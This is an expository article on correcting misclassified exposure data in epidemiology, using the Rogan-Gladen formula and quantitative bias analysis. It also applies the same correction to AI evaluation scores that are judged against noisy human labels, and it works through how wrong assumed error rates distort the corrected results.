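# When Assumed Label Error Rates Are Wrong: Checking Corrections for Misclassified Data and for AI Scores Based on Noisy Human Labels

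## How misclassified data are corrected

Epidemiologists, who study how often diseases occur and what causes them, often sort people into two groups, such as ill and well or smoker and non-smoker, and count them. Some people usually end up in the wrong group, for example because a rapid test misses an infection or a patient forgets a drug she took ten years ago. These errors are called misclassification. For decades epidemiologists have had a short formula that converts the recorded counts into the counts perfect classification would have given. They must enter how often the classification is wrong, and they often assume this figure.

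People who evaluate AI systems have much the same problem, because they commonly score a system against human labels, some of which are wrong. The epidemiologists' algebra applies almost unchanged, including its dependence on assumed error rates. Most epidemiologists do not use it, however. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* (Gerlach-Wood, Tilling and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 565 medical studies in which 44% mentioned measurement error, and only 7% of those, about 17 studies, investigated or corrected it.

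### From the truth to the record and back

In a case-control study, researchers select people who have a disease (the cases) and people who do not (the controls), then ask both groups about a past exposure. In an invented study of 2,000 cases and 2,000 controls, the exposure is contact with a solvent at work. In truth, 30% of the cases and 15% of the controls were exposed, but the researchers have only each person's questionnaire answer, which is that person's label. For the cases, the true exposures and the labels compare as follows.

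| Cases | Truly exposed | Truly unexposed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled exposed | 540 | 70 | 610 |
| Labelled unexposed | 60 | 1,330 | 1,390 |
| Total | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |

Label sensitivity, written Se, is the probability that a truly positive item gets a positive label. In the first column, it is 540 out of 600, or 0.90. Label specificity is the probability that a truly negative item gets a negative label, here 1,330 out of 1,400, or 0.95. It is often easier to work with the error rates, which are one minus these values. The false-negative rate is 0.10 and the false-positive rate, f, is 0.05.

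Reading along a row gives the positive predictive value, the share of cases labelled exposed that really were exposed. Here it is 540 of 610, or 89%. This value depends on how common the exposure is, so a value from one population may not hold in another. The correction uses the two error rates instead, mainly because they do not depend on prevalence in this way.

The researchers see only the right-hand column, 610 against 1,390. Write p for the true proportion exposed and q for the observed one. A share p of the people are truly exposed, and a fraction Se of them get a positive label. The remaining share, 1 − p, are not exposed, and a fraction f of them get a positive label anyway. Adding the two streams gives

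q = Se·p + f·(1 − p)

For the cases this is 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.305. Collecting the terms in p turns the equation into q = f + (Se − f)·p, and from there it takes one subtraction and one division to get back to the truth:

p = (q − f) / (Se − f)

This adjustment is named after Rogan and Gladen, who presented it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) and showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives an equivalent formula that uses specificity instead of f.

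In the middle form of the equation, as the true proportion rises from 0 to 100%, the observed proportion rises only from f to Se, or from 5% to 90% in this example. The correction stretches this narrower range back to 0 to 100%. If Se and f are equal, a positive label is as likely for an unexposed person as for an exposed one, so the labels hold no information about p and the denominator is zero.

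With the same questionnaire and error rates, 270 of the 300 truly exposed controls and 85 of the 1,700 unexposed ones get a positive label, for a total of 355, or 17.75% of the controls. The usual summary of such a study is the odds ratio, the odds of exposure among cases divided by the odds among controls, where 1 means no association.

| | Cases exposed | Controls exposed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
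| Truth | 30% | 15% | 2.43 |
| Observed | 30.5% | 17.75% | 2.03 |
| Corrected with Se 0.90, f 0.05 | 30% | 15% | 2.43 |

Misclassification barely changes the proportion of cases labelled exposed, because 60 missed exposures and 70 false positives nearly cancel. Among the controls, there are 85 false positives and only 30 missed exposures. The false positives make up almost a quarter of the controls labelled exposed, so the two groups look more alike than they are. The correction recovers the true proportions exactly, giving (0.305 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.30 for the cases and (0.1775 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.15 for the controls.

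The corrected 2.43 is not stronger evidence than the raw 2.03, because the correction also increases the sampling error. The standard error of each corrected proportion is 1/0.85 times the original, or about 18% larger. Gustafson and McCandless (2010), in *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies*, point out that this kind of correction moves the estimate further from 1 but often does not strengthen the evidence for the effect's apparent direction.

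### Where the error rates come from

Se and f are bias parameters, meaning numbers that the analyst must assume or take from outside the data to correct for an error. The solvent study cannot supply them because it yields only two observed proportions, which are not enough to determine four unknowns (the true proportion in each group, the label sensitivity and the label specificity). The questionnaire would have produced the same 610 and 355 positive answers if it were flawless and the true proportions were 30.5% and 17.75%, and adding participants would not help distinguish that situation from the one with label errors.

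The data can exclude some assumed error rates. For any label that does better than chance, the observed proportion has to lie between the false-positive rate and the sensitivity. The controls' 17.75% therefore rules out a false-positive rate above 0.1775, and the cases' 30.5% rules out a sensitivity below 0.305. Beyond those limits, the correction formula gives a negative count or a probability above one. Edwards and colleagues advise dropping such values and read them as a sign that the knowledge behind the assumption was flawed or came from people unlike those in the study. The check is rather coarse, since a sensitivity of 0.50 would pass it in the solvent study.

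The better source of error rates is a validation study, in which researchers compare the error-prone measure with a trustworthy one in the same people. Edwards and colleagues give an example from an East African survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Another team had already compared a rapid test common in the region with a laboratory assay, also in pregnant people. The rapid test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave one false positive among 32 people without HIV. These results give a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969, which lower the estimated prevalence in the survey from 5.3% to 2.4%.

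The 95% confidence interval around that 2.4% runs from 0 to 9.7%. Edwards and colleagues give a variance formula with one term for the main survey and one for each error rate. With their numbers, about four fifths of the variance comes from the term for specificity, which was estimated from 32 people, so a bigger main survey would barely have narrowed the interval. Lash, Fox and colleagues (2014) say more generally, in *Good practices for quantitative bias analysis*, that it is often worth spending a substantial part of a study's budget on validating a subsample, even if that means a smaller overall sample. They caution that people who agree to the extra tests or diaries tend to differ from those who refuse, possibly in how accurately they report.

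Analysts who have figures for Se and f, or at least guesses, treat them in one of three ways, collectively called quantitative bias analysis.

Simple bias analysis, the most basic correction, fixes one value for each parameter and reports one corrected result. *Quantitative Bias Analysis for Epidemiologic Data*, Haine's guide to a software package, applies it to a case-control study of smoking and pneumococcal disease, a bacterial infection. With sensitivity at 0.94 and specificity at 0.97 in both groups, the odds ratio rises from 4.32 to 5.02, and its 95% interval changes from 2.96–6.31 to 3.28–7.69. The corrected interval accounts only for sampling error because the analysis treats 0.94 and 0.97 as known.

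A multidimensional analysis repeats the correction over a grid of values. Haine's grid for the smoking data starts at a label sensitivity of 0.582 and a specificity of 0.762, just inside the limits for possible results, and the corrected odds ratio ranges from 4.32 to more than 400. The most extreme results are not credible, but the grid doesn't weight its cells, so readers must judge which values are plausible. The grid is more useful for finding the tipping point, the value of a bias parameter at which the conclusion changes, because readers can then judge whether labels that bad are believable.

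Probabilistic analysis weights the possible values of each parameter by describing them with a probability distribution. A computer draws a pair of values, applies the correction and stores the odds ratio, repeating this many thousands of times. In the version described in Columbia Public Health's *Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis of Misclassification*, each round uses the drawn values to calculate predictive values and then randomly reclassifies every person according to them, so the analyst can still adjust for age or sex afterwards. The median of the stored results is the estimate, and the central 95% of them form the interval. Lash and colleagues warn against drawing the values for cases and controls independently when both groups answered the same questionnaire. A questionnaire that works well in one group most likely works well in the other, so independent draws produce many combinations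 that hardly ever occur.

Correcting for misclassification can make an interval much wider. Gustafson and McCandless reanalysed a well-known study of coffee and pancreatic cancer with 367 cases and 643 controls. The ordinary odds ratio was 2.75, with an interval of 1.66 to 4.55. They gave the label sensitivity and specificity distributions centred on 0.9 and used a Bayesian analysis, in which the data can also revise those distributions. The interval became 1.99 to 75.1. The lower limit moved further from 1, although later research largely refuted the link with coffee. Correcting one kind of error leaves the others in place, and here it made the link look slightly better supported.

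### Errors that differ between groups

The solvent example used the same two error rates for cases and controls, which makes the misclassification non-differential. Misclassification is differential when the error rates differ between the groups being compared. The classic cause is a difference in memory, because people with a serious illness have searched their past for a reason and healthy controls have not.

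Differential errors can create an association where none exists. Suppose that 15% of both groups were truly exposed and f is 0.05 throughout, but cases report a true exposure 90% of the time and controls only 70%. The observed proportions are then 17.75% and 14.75%, which gives an odds ratio of 1.25 instead of the true value of 1. The European Food Safety Authority says in its *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* that non-differential errors, with some exceptions, bias an estimate towards no effect. Gerlach-Wood and colleagues call it a common misconception that the bias is always in that direction, because the direction depends, among other things, on which variable is misclassified and whether errors in different variables are related.

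When error rates differ between the two groups, the analyst applies the same formula within each group, using that group's own Se and f. This requires four bias parameters instead of two, and four are harder to obtain.

*Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* (Ghoreishi, Kurth and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a corrected estimate can depend on whether error rates are assumed to be equal in people with and without the outcome. The study compared whether 11,180 American adults called themselves vegetarian with what they said they had eaten on one or two particular days. Of the self-described vegetarians, 68% had eaten meat, poultry or fish. With the food recall taken as the truth, self-description had a sensitivity of 32% and a specificity of 98%, and the error rates differed between people with and without each of four health conditions.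 For low bone density, the odds ratio was 1.11 with the self-description and 1.27 with the food recall. A probabilistic correction that assumed equal error rates gave 2.16, with an interval of 1.06 to 4.94, which excludes 1. A correction that let the rates differ gave 1.33, with an interval of 0.45 to 3.54.

The closeness of 1.33 to 1.27 is not independent confirmation, because the error rates came from the same people and the same food recall. Ghoreishi and colleagues acknowledge that the recall is not a gold standard. It counts someone who happened to eat no meat for two days as a vegetarian, so part of the low 32% must come from errors in the recall rather than in the label. The researchers also ran into impossible values, because only 2.2% of the sample called themselves vegetarian and any draw with a false-positive rate above 2.2% produces a negative number of vegetarians. They avoided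 this by using predictive values, which cannot give negative counts.

### Human labels as the misclassified variable

The same equation applies when the items are an AI system's answers and the hidden fact is whether each answer is correct. A human reviewer marks each answer right or wrong, and that mark is the label. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives the equation in different letters, expressing the share of answers marked correct in terms of the true accuracy and the reviewer's sensitivity (Se) and false-positive rate (f). Suppose, with the same numbers as in the solvent example, that one system gets 30% of a hard test right and another gets 15%, and that the reviewer accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The systems' observed scores are then 30.5% and 17.75%. Correcting them requires Se and f, which cannot be determined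 from the scores alone.

Researchers have used the correction in AI evaluation, though sometimes to correct an AI's labels rather than human ones. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, an AI judge decided whether each of 65,704 pairs drawn from different reviewers was similar. On a calibration set, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers put those rates into the Rogan-Gladen formula. The calibration set held no pairs in which both reviewers were human, but the researchers applied the same rates to such pairs, an approach they described as plausible but untested. As in the HIV survey, error rates measured on one population were used on another.

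Correcting human labels is less straightforward than correcting blood test results, for two reasons. The first is that label error has several sources. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats labelling as a measurement and splits its error into parts due to the item, the annotator and the occasion. Some items are harder than others, and a single Se and f for a whole dataset averages over those differences. In tasks such as spotting hate speech, annotators may also disagree without anyone being wrong, so there may not be a true p to recover. The second reason applies when the labels are a fixed answer key written before the system ran. Where the key is wrong, a right answer loses credit and a system that makes the same mistake gains it, so how often the key and the system err together also matters.

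Choi and colleagues conclude that one human label per answer is generally not enough to determine a system's accuracy when the reviewer's error rates are unknown. The missing information has to come from further assumptions, from several people labelling the same answers, or from experts who settle the disputed ones.

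## What an error of a factor of two does to a correction

The error rates analysts use in a correction are seldom exact. An error of a factor of two is a convenient benchmark for a moderately bad figure, but its meaning depends on which number the analyst doubles.

### Which number doubles

If a label has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.84, its false-negative rate is 0.10. The sensitivity cannot double, because a probability cannot exceed 1, but the false-negative rate can. Doubling it to 0.20 lowers the sensitivity to 0.80, and halving it to 0.05 raises the sensitivity to 0.95.

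Some analysts describe the quality of a label with a single number, the misclassification odds ratio. This is the odds of a positive label for truly positive items divided by the same odds for truly negative items:

misclassification odds ratio = [Se / (1 − Se)] ÷ [f / (1 − f)]

Here the odds ratio is 9 ÷ 0.1905, or 47.25. At a fixed specificity, multiplying this ratio by f/(1 − f) gives the odds of a positive label for a truly positive item, and dividing those odds by one plus the odds gives the label sensitivity, Se. Doubling the ratio to 94.5 gives odds of 18 and a sensitivity of 18/19, about 0.95. Halving it gives odds of 4.5 and a sensitivity of about 0.82.

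Logistic regression expresses label error on another scale, log-odds. When it is used to predict the label from the truth, its coefficient is the natural logarithm of the misclassification odds ratio. For this label, the coefficient is 3.86. Doubling it squares the odds ratio, from 47.25 to about 2,230, which would make the label almost perfect at detecting positives.

| What changes by a factor of two | Se if halved | Se if doubled |
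|---|---|---|
| False-negative rate (0.10) | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Misclassification odds ratio (47.25), specificity fixed | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Log-odds coefficient (3.86), specificity fixed | 0.57 | 0.998 |

When both error rates are small, the misclassification odds ratio is roughly 1 divided by their product, so halving one error rate roughly doubles the ratio. A factor of two therefore means nearly the same thing on either scale, though in opposite directions. A factor of two in the coefficient changes the sensitivity much more. "We allowed for a factor of two" could describe a label sensitivity between 0.80 and 0.95 if the factor applies to the error rate, or between 0.57 and 0.998 if it applies to the coefficient.

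Published ranges can mislead for the same reason. Wang, Hubbard and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing robustness of hazard ratio estimates to outcome misclassification*, studied blood sugar and Alzheimer's disease, using a doctor's diagnosis as the label and the state of the brain at autopsy as the truth. They varied the label sensitivity from 0.3 to 0.5 and the label specificity from 0.97 to 0.99. The sensitivity range is ten times as wide, but the rate of missed cases varies only from 50% to 70%, a factor of 1.4, while the rate of false positives varies from 1% to 3%, a factor of three.

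The factor-of-two check repeats a correction with each assumed error rate halved, and again with each rate doubled. Error rates are the most practical scale for this check because a validation study counts errors.

### The solvent study with wrong error rates

In the invented solvent study, the true odds ratio is 2.43, the true false-negative rate is 0.10, and the true false-positive rate is 0.05. Suppose the analyst corrects the two observed proportions with the wrong rates.

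| Assumed error rates | Cases exposed | Controls exposed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 30.5% | 17.75% | 2.03 |
| Correct rates | 30.0% | 15.0% | 2.43 |
| False-negative rate halved (0.05) | 28.3% | 14.2% | 2.40 |
| False-negative rate doubled (0.20) | 34.0% | 17.0% | 2.52 |
| False-positive rate halved (0.025) | 32.0% | 17.4% | 2.23 |
| False-positive rate doubled (0.10) | 25.6% | 9.7% | 3.21 |
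| Both halved | 30.3% | 16.5% | 2.20 |
| Both doubled | 29.3% | 11.1% | 3.33 |

Halving or doubling the false-negative rate barely changes the odds ratio, which stays between 2.40 and 2.52. Halving the false-positive rate lowers the odds ratio by 0.20, to 2.23, and doubling it raises the odds ratio by 0.78, to 3.21. These changes are larger even though the false-positive rate is the smaller of the two and changes by fewer percentage points.

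### Why the false-positive rate matters more here

The correction is p = (q − f) / (Se − f), where q is the observed proportion and p the true one. Write D for the divisor, Se − f, which is the same as Se + Sp − 1. Differentiating p with respect to each error rate shows how far a small mistake in that rate moves the answer:

∂p/∂f = −(1 − p) / D

∂p/∂Se = −p / D

Only truly unexposed people can be false positives, so an error in f affects the corrected estimate in proportion to the unexposed share, 1 − p. An error in Se affects it in proportion to the exposed share, p. Among the controls, 85% are unexposed and D is 0.85. Overstating f by one percentage point therefore lowers the corrected 15% by a full point, while overstating Se by one point lowers it by less than a fifth of a point. This difference grows as the exposure becomes rarer. Both effects are divided by D, so they are larger when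 the label is poor and D is small.

The odds ratio adds a second reason. The corrected odds of exposure in a group are (q − f) / (Se − q), so with q₁ for the cases and q₀ for the controls the corrected odds ratio is

(q₁ − f) / (q₀ − f) × (Se − q₀) / (Se − q₁)

In the solvent study this is 2.00 × 1.21. The assumed f enters only the first fraction. The denominator of that fraction, 0.1775 − 0.05, is small, so a modest change in f changes the fraction a lot. Se enters only the second fraction, where 0.90 is far from both observed proportions. Near the correct values, a change of one percentage point in f changes the odds ratio by about 4%, and the same change in Se changes it by about 0.3%.

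If most people are exposed, an error in the assumed sensitivity matters more than one in the specificity. In *A comparison of sensitivity-specificity imputation, direct imputation and fully Bayesian analysis*, Corbin, Haslett and colleagues treated the recorded smoking status in a New Zealand study of smoking and lung cancer as the truth, then deliberately relabelled 20% of the smokers as never-smokers and 10% of the never-smokers as smokers. The odds ratio fell from 8.18 to 3.08. When they corrected the relabelled data with various assumed rates, the result depended more on the label sensitivity than on the specificity. Smoking was common, and 76% of the male cases (q₁) still had a smoker's label after the relabelling. This is close to the true label sensitivity (Se) of 0.80, so the denominator Se − q₁ was small.

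Recorded exposures in epidemiology are often rare, and for a rare exposure, a bias analysis that varies only the label sensitivity tests very little. Putri, Lundholm and colleagues (2026), in *Cat exposure and asthma outcomes in a cohort of children*, used Sweden's new cat register to find out which of 30,277 children with asthma and allergy lived with a cat. The register listed a cat for 9.4% of them. Because many owners had not yet registered, the researchers ran three scenarios, with the most likely label sensitivity at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 and the same range of specificity, 0.90 to 1.00, in each. The corrected odds ratios for asthma attacks were 0.89, 0.90 and 0.90. It may well be true that few parents register a cat they do not have, but the three results agree because of the algebra of the correction, so their agreement is little evidence that misclassification is harmless.

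*Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* fixes the label specificity at 1.00, arguing that a clinician has to assign the stress diagnosis. Its 20,000 simulated corrections therefore can't show how a few false positive codes would affect the results.

A vaccine study shows that even a small false-positive rate can change a corrected estimate. In *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, Eusebi, Speybroeck and colleagues (2023) reanalysed data from people in Ontario who had symptoms and took a PCR test. Of 3,874 vaccinated people, 57 tested positive (1.5%), against 51,220 of 302,761 unvaccinated people (16.9%). The uncorrected odds ratio is 0.07, or a vaccine effectiveness of 93%. They corrected this estimate using two published sets of error rates for the PCR test. A sensitivity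 of 0.68 and a specificity of 0.99 raised it to about 97% (96.4% in the paper's table and 97.3% in its text). A sensitivity of 0.957 and a specificity close to 1.00 left it between 93% and 94%.

The first odds ratio is roughly half the second, although the difference looks small on the effectiveness scale. Eusebi and colleagues conclude that published estimates should be fairly robust. The formula above separates the two causes. With a false-positive rate of 1%, raising the test's sensitivity from 0.68 to 0.957 moves the corrected odds ratio only from 0.023 to 0.025. Halving the false-positive rate to 0.5%, with sensitivity still at 0.68, nearly doubles the odds ratio to 0.045. At a rate of 2%, the correction gives no answer, because false positives among the vaccinated would exceed the 1.5% who tested positive.

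### Impossible values, and the values next to them

In the solvent study, the observed proportion among controls, q₀, is 0.1775, so the false-positive rate f cannot exceed 0.1775. Because the correction divides by q₀ − f, the corrected odds ratio grows quickly well before f reaches that limit. It is 3.21 at an assumed rate of 0.10, 6.84 at 0.15, 21.9 at 0.17, and 63 at 0.175.

Some published warnings sound much worse than the results in the solvent table. Saskin (2000), in *Case-control studies with misclassified exposure*, found that even the smallest differences between guessed and true rates can produce very wrong odds ratios if the analyst treats the guesses as exact. Whether this happens depends on how close the assumed rate is to the limit. For the solvent questionnaire, an error of one percentage point is a minor problem at an f of 0.05, but at 0.16 it roughly doubles the odds ratio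 or cuts it by about a third.

Doubling the assumed false-positive rate gives a possible value only if the assumed rate is less than half the smallest observed proportion, which in the solvent study means less than 0.089. If the doubled value is impossible, the data rule out a true rate twice the assumed one. The analyst should still try values between the assumed rate and the smallest observed proportion, where the corrected result may be very large.

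How analysts handle impossible values affects the answer. *Effect of alcohol consumption on breast cancer* (Pakzad, Nedjat and colleagues, 2023) compared 932 women with breast cancer and 1,000 women without it in Tehran. Only 4.3% of the cases and 2.9% of the controls said they drank alcohol. For the error rates, the researchers pooled nine validation studies and got a label sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 92%. The central value for specificity was impossible, because it means that 8% of non-drinkers would say they drink, which is more than the share of women in either group who said so.

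The analysis drew error rates at random and discarded any draw that gave an impossible result. For the controls, this meant discarding every draw with a specificity of 0.971 or below. Under one of the distributions the researchers used, a triangle from 0.77 to 1 with its peak at 0.92, fewer than one draw in twenty exceeds that value. The published result thus comes from the upper tail of the assumed distribution and depends on that tail's exact shape. When error rates were assumed equal for cases and controls, three distributions with almost the same centre changed the odds ratio from 1.05 to 1.82, 1.96 and 2.29. Pakzad and colleagues conclude that the correction turned a null result into a substantial association. A more cautious reading is that the nine studies described people unlike the women in Tehran, where, as the researchers note, stigma discourages women from admitting that they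 drink. Few non-drinkers there would have a reason to claim that they do.

Corbin and colleagues' data were possible only with a label sensitivity above 0.76, so instead of discarding lower draws, they raised them to 0.77. This changed 88% of 10,000 draws under one of their four distributions and fewer than 1% under another. Raising the draws keeps them all but concentrates them at the edge of the possible range, where the corrected odds ratio is largest. Discarding them avoids this but hides how badly the assumption fits, unless the analyst reports how many draws were kept. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, an evaluation of software that looks for signs of stroke in head scans, reports this. The researchers corrected the software's accuracy for possible errors in the radiologists' consensus, which served as the truth, and used the share of 50,000 draws kept to help judge whether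 their assumptions fitted the data. A very low share is a good reason to question the assumption before interpreting the result.

### When a correction is worse than none

The uncorrected odds ratio in the solvent study is 2.03, too low by a factor of 1.19. Correcting it with double the true false-positive rate gives 3.21, too high by a factor of 1.32, which is a larger error than leaving the data uncorrected. Correction makes the estimate worse when the assumed rate is above about 0.086, which is about 70% higher than the true rate.

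Underestimating the error rates is much safer than overestimating them. With the same rates in both groups and q₁ larger than q₀, the corrected odds ratio rises steadily as either assumed error rate rises. It is 2.03, the uncorrected value, when both assumed rates are zero, and 2.43, the true value, when both are correct. Sampling error aside, assuming rates between zero and their true values therefore removes some of the bias and never adds to it. This is a decent argument for preferring the lower of two plausible error rates when nothing else decides between them, provided the error rates are equal in the two groups.

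This safety does not extend to a single proportion. The two kinds of error nearly cancel among the cases, so their uncorrected 30.5% is only half a percentage point from the truth. Halving or doubling either assumed error rate, with the other one correct, gives a corrected figure at least 1.7 points off. The errors nearly cancel by chance, and the analyst cannot tell from the data that they do.

When misclassification is severe, correcting is more likely to help than to hurt. Corbin and colleagues corrected misclassified smoking data with assumed sensitivities from 0.7 to 0.9 and specificities from 0.8 to 1, so the assumed false-positive rate ranged from zero to twice its true value. They report that every corrected odds ratio, from 3.96 to 15.67, was closer to the true 8.18 than the uncorrected 3.08 was. This is true on a ratio scale, where 15.67 is too high by a factor of 1.9 and 3.08 is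 too low by a factor of 2.7. It is false for absolute differences, since 15.67 is too high by 7.5 and 3.08 is too low by 5.1. Odds ratios are usually compared on a ratio scale, but the overshoot may matter to a reader who uses them to estimate how many cancers smoking causes.

When the assumed rates were far from the true ones, the 95% interval from a correction with fixed rates often missed 8.18. The intervals that allowed for uncertainty in the rates always included 8.18, but they were very wide, and one ran from 2.99 to 23.17.

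### Assuming equal error rates when they differ

All these calculations used the same error rates for cases and controls, so the corrected difference between the groups, p₁ − p₀, is the observed difference divided by D. If the assumed error rates are better than chance, D is positive and no larger than 1, so the correction keeps the direction of the association and can only make it look stronger. This is true even if the assumed rates are wrong.

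A grid of corrections can look more reassuring than it is. *Vitamin D and Calcium Supplement Use and High-Risk Breast Cancer*, a case-control study of women who carry BRCA mutations, found less supplement use among the cases and tested whether misclassification could reverse the finding. When error rates were equal in cases and controls, the corrected odds ratio rose above 1 only with a sensitivity below 0.6 and a specificity below 0.3. These values add up to less than 1, so the labels would be worse than chance and the correction would divide by a negative number. With equal error rates, correcting for labels that are better than chance cannot reverse the direction of a result in any data set, so the informative part of the grid is the part with unequal rates. There, the direction also changed when sensitivity and specificity were both above 0.6 but higher in the controls than in the cases.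 The researchers thought this unlikely, because they expected women with cancer to remember their supplements better.

Wrongly assuming that cases and controls have the same error rates can distort a correction more than misstating a shared rate by a factor of two. In this example, the true odds ratio is still 2.43 and the cases' error rates are still 0.10 and 0.05, but one of the controls' rates differs by a factor of two from the corresponding rate for cases. The analyst doesn't know this and corrects both groups with the cases' rates.

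| Controls' true error rate | Uncorrected odds ratio | Corrected as if equal |
|---|---|---|
| False-negative rate 0.05 | 1.93 | 2.27 |
| False-negative rate 0.20 | 2.26 | 2.81 |
| False-positive rate 0.025 | 2.37 | 3.00 |
| False-positive rate 0.10 | 1.56 | 1.71 |

In the second and third rows, the correction makes the estimate worse. The controls had fewer false positives or more missed exposures than the cases, which raised the observed odds ratio. The correction then enlarged this excess along with the real difference. The false-negative rate also matters more here than in the earlier table, because a mistake that affects only one group no longer cancels out between the groups.

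Vestergaard, Haug and colleagues (2024), in *Validity of self-reported night shift work among women*, measured how much error rates differ between cases and controls. They asked 225 Danish hospital employees who had had breast cancer, and 1,800 matched colleagues who had not, whether they had ever regularly worked nights, and compared the answers with payroll records. The self-reports had a sensitivity of 86.2% among cases and 80.6% among controls, and a specificity of 82.6% and 83.7%, respectively. The researchers applied these rates to a hypothetical study of 6,000 cases and 6,000 controls with an odds ratio of 1.12, taken from a pooled analysis of earlier studies. The corrected odds ratio was 1.05.

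Their published counts can also be used to try the opposite assumption, that both groups have the same error rates. If both have the controls' rates, the corrected odds ratio is 1.28, and if both have the cases' rates it is 1.31, so the correction moves the odds ratio away from 1 instead of towards it. Setting only the two sensitivities equal, at the controls' value, gives 1.17, and setting only the two specificities equal gives 1.16. A gap of about one percentage point in the false-positive rate therefore has about as much influence as a gap of nearly six points in the false-negative rate. The controls' error rates imply that about 830 of the 1,560 controls who report night work in the hypothetical study are false positives, so the correction is very sensitive to f.

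The study cannot establish that the rates differ. The difference in label sensitivity was 5.6 points with a 95% interval from −4.8 to 16.0, and the difference in specificity was −1.1 points with an interval from −7.4 to 5.2. An analyst who found no statistically significant difference and therefore assumed equal rates would have reported 1.28 as an improvement on 1.12. A non-significant result is a poor reason to assume equal rates when the answer depends on such small differences.

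Burstyn and Luta (2025), in *Advice on better utilization of validation data to adjust odds ratios*, objected to the use of fixed rates and reanalysed the same data with the uncertainty in all four rates included. A probabilistic analysis gave a median odds ratio of 1.00, with an interval from 0.48 to 1.31. A Bayesian analysis gave 0.97, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.71. They also found that rounded counts had made the original interval for 1.05 too narrow, and that it should have run from 0.88 to 1.27 instead of 0.95 to 1.16. Kolstad, Vestergaard and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Drs. Igor Burstyn and George Luta's letter*, accepted the wider interval and agreed that differences in memory could explain the whole association. The three central estimates are close, and the main change is in the width of the intervals. The probabilistic and Bayesian intervals both contain 1.28, the odds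 ratio that equal error rates would give, so the validation data do not exclude it.

In the vegetarian study by Ghoreishi and colleagues, a correction with equal error rates nearly doubled the odds ratio for low bone density, although the false positive rates of the two groups differed by even less. Among people whose food recall included meat or fish, 1.8% of those with low bone density called themselves vegetarian, against 1.3% of those without it. Only 2.7% and 2.0% of the two groups were labeled vegetarian, so most of the positive labels were false, and half a percentage point was a large part of what remained after subtracting f. With the raw counts, the odds ratio is 1.40 using the food recall and 2.23 using a correction that pools the error rates.

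For the study's three other health outcomes, the adjusted odds ratios were as follows.

| Outcome | Self-description, uncorrected | Food recall | Corrected, equal rates | Corrected, separate rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cholesterol | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Depression | 0.76 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.49 |
| Poor bowel health | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.40 | 1.08 |

The researchers took the food recall as the truth. By that standard, the correction with equal rates was worse than no correction for bone density, cholesterol and bowel health, but it came very close to the recall figure for depression. The correction with separate rates beat the uncorrected figure for bone density and depression but not for cholesterol or bowel health, even though the researchers took the rates from the same people whose data they were correcting. Small numbers were part of the problem. Only 29 depressed participants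 had eaten no meat or fish according to the recall, and four of them called themselves vegetarian, so the label sensitivity for that group rests on four people.

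## What simulations found when the assumed parameters were wrong

The vegetarian study compared its corrections with a food recall that had its own errors, so nobody can be sure which correction came closest to the truth. In a simulation, researchers know the true effect because they create the population themselves. They add errors to the data and check whether a correction recovers the effect, both with the right bias parameters and with wrong ones.

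### Eleven parameters, each off by 25%

Studies with misclassified data usually have other biases too. A factor that nobody recorded may influence both the exposure and the outcome (confounding), and people with a certain exposure or outcome may be more likely to take part (selection bias). Analysts usually correct these biases one at a time, in the reverse of the order in which they arose, and changing the order can change the result. Brendel, Torres and Arah (2023), in *Simultaneous adjustment of uncontrolled confounding, selection bias and misclassification in multiple-bias modelling*, proposed correcting them all at once and tested how well this works when the assumed parameters are wrong.

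They generated two datasets of 100,000 people, in which the true odds ratio between exposure and outcome was 2.00. Both had a hidden confounder, selective participation and an error-prone exposure label. The biases were strong in one dataset and weak in the other, but the labels were poor in both. In the strong-bias dataset, the simulation's formulas imply that a truly exposed person had a 65% chance of a positive label without the outcome and 70% with it. For an unexposed person, the chances were 27% and 31%. The misclassification odds ratio was 5 in that dataset and 15 in the weak-bias one, compared with 171 for the questionnaire in the solvent study. Without correction, the estimated odds ratio was 1.46 with strong biases and 1.54 with weak ones.

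The correction uses each person's label, outcome and recorded confounder to calculate the probability that the person was truly exposed, then draws a true exposure at random with that probability. It fills in the hidden confounder in a similar way, from the drawn exposure and the outcome. It then gives extra weight to the kinds of people who seldom took part, and fits an ordinary regression to the completed data to get the corrected odds ratio.

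These probabilities come from three logistic regressions, whose eleven coefficients are the bias parameters. Brendel and colleagues had generated the hidden variables, so they could fit the regressions to get the correct values. With those values, the corrected odds ratio was 2.03 in the strong-bias dataset and 2.01 in the weak-bias one. They then converted each coefficient to an odds ratio and raised or lowered that ratio by 25%.

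| Parameters changed | Strong biases, 25% too high | Strong biases, 25% too low | Weak biases, 25% too high | Weak biases, 25% too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three for the hidden confounder | 1.92 | 2.18 | 1.95 | 2.03 |
| Four for participation | 2.06 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 2.01 |
| Four for the true exposure | 2.40 | 1.57 | 2.24 | 1.64 |
| Only the one linking true exposure to the outcome | 2.47 | 1.58 | 2.35 | 1.63 |

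Even when all eleven parameters were moved by 25% in the same direction, the corrected odds ratio was closer to 2.00 than the uncorrected one in both datasets. The paper concludes that an estimate corrected with near-accurate parameters is more valid than an uncorrected one if the analyst has identified the biases correctly.

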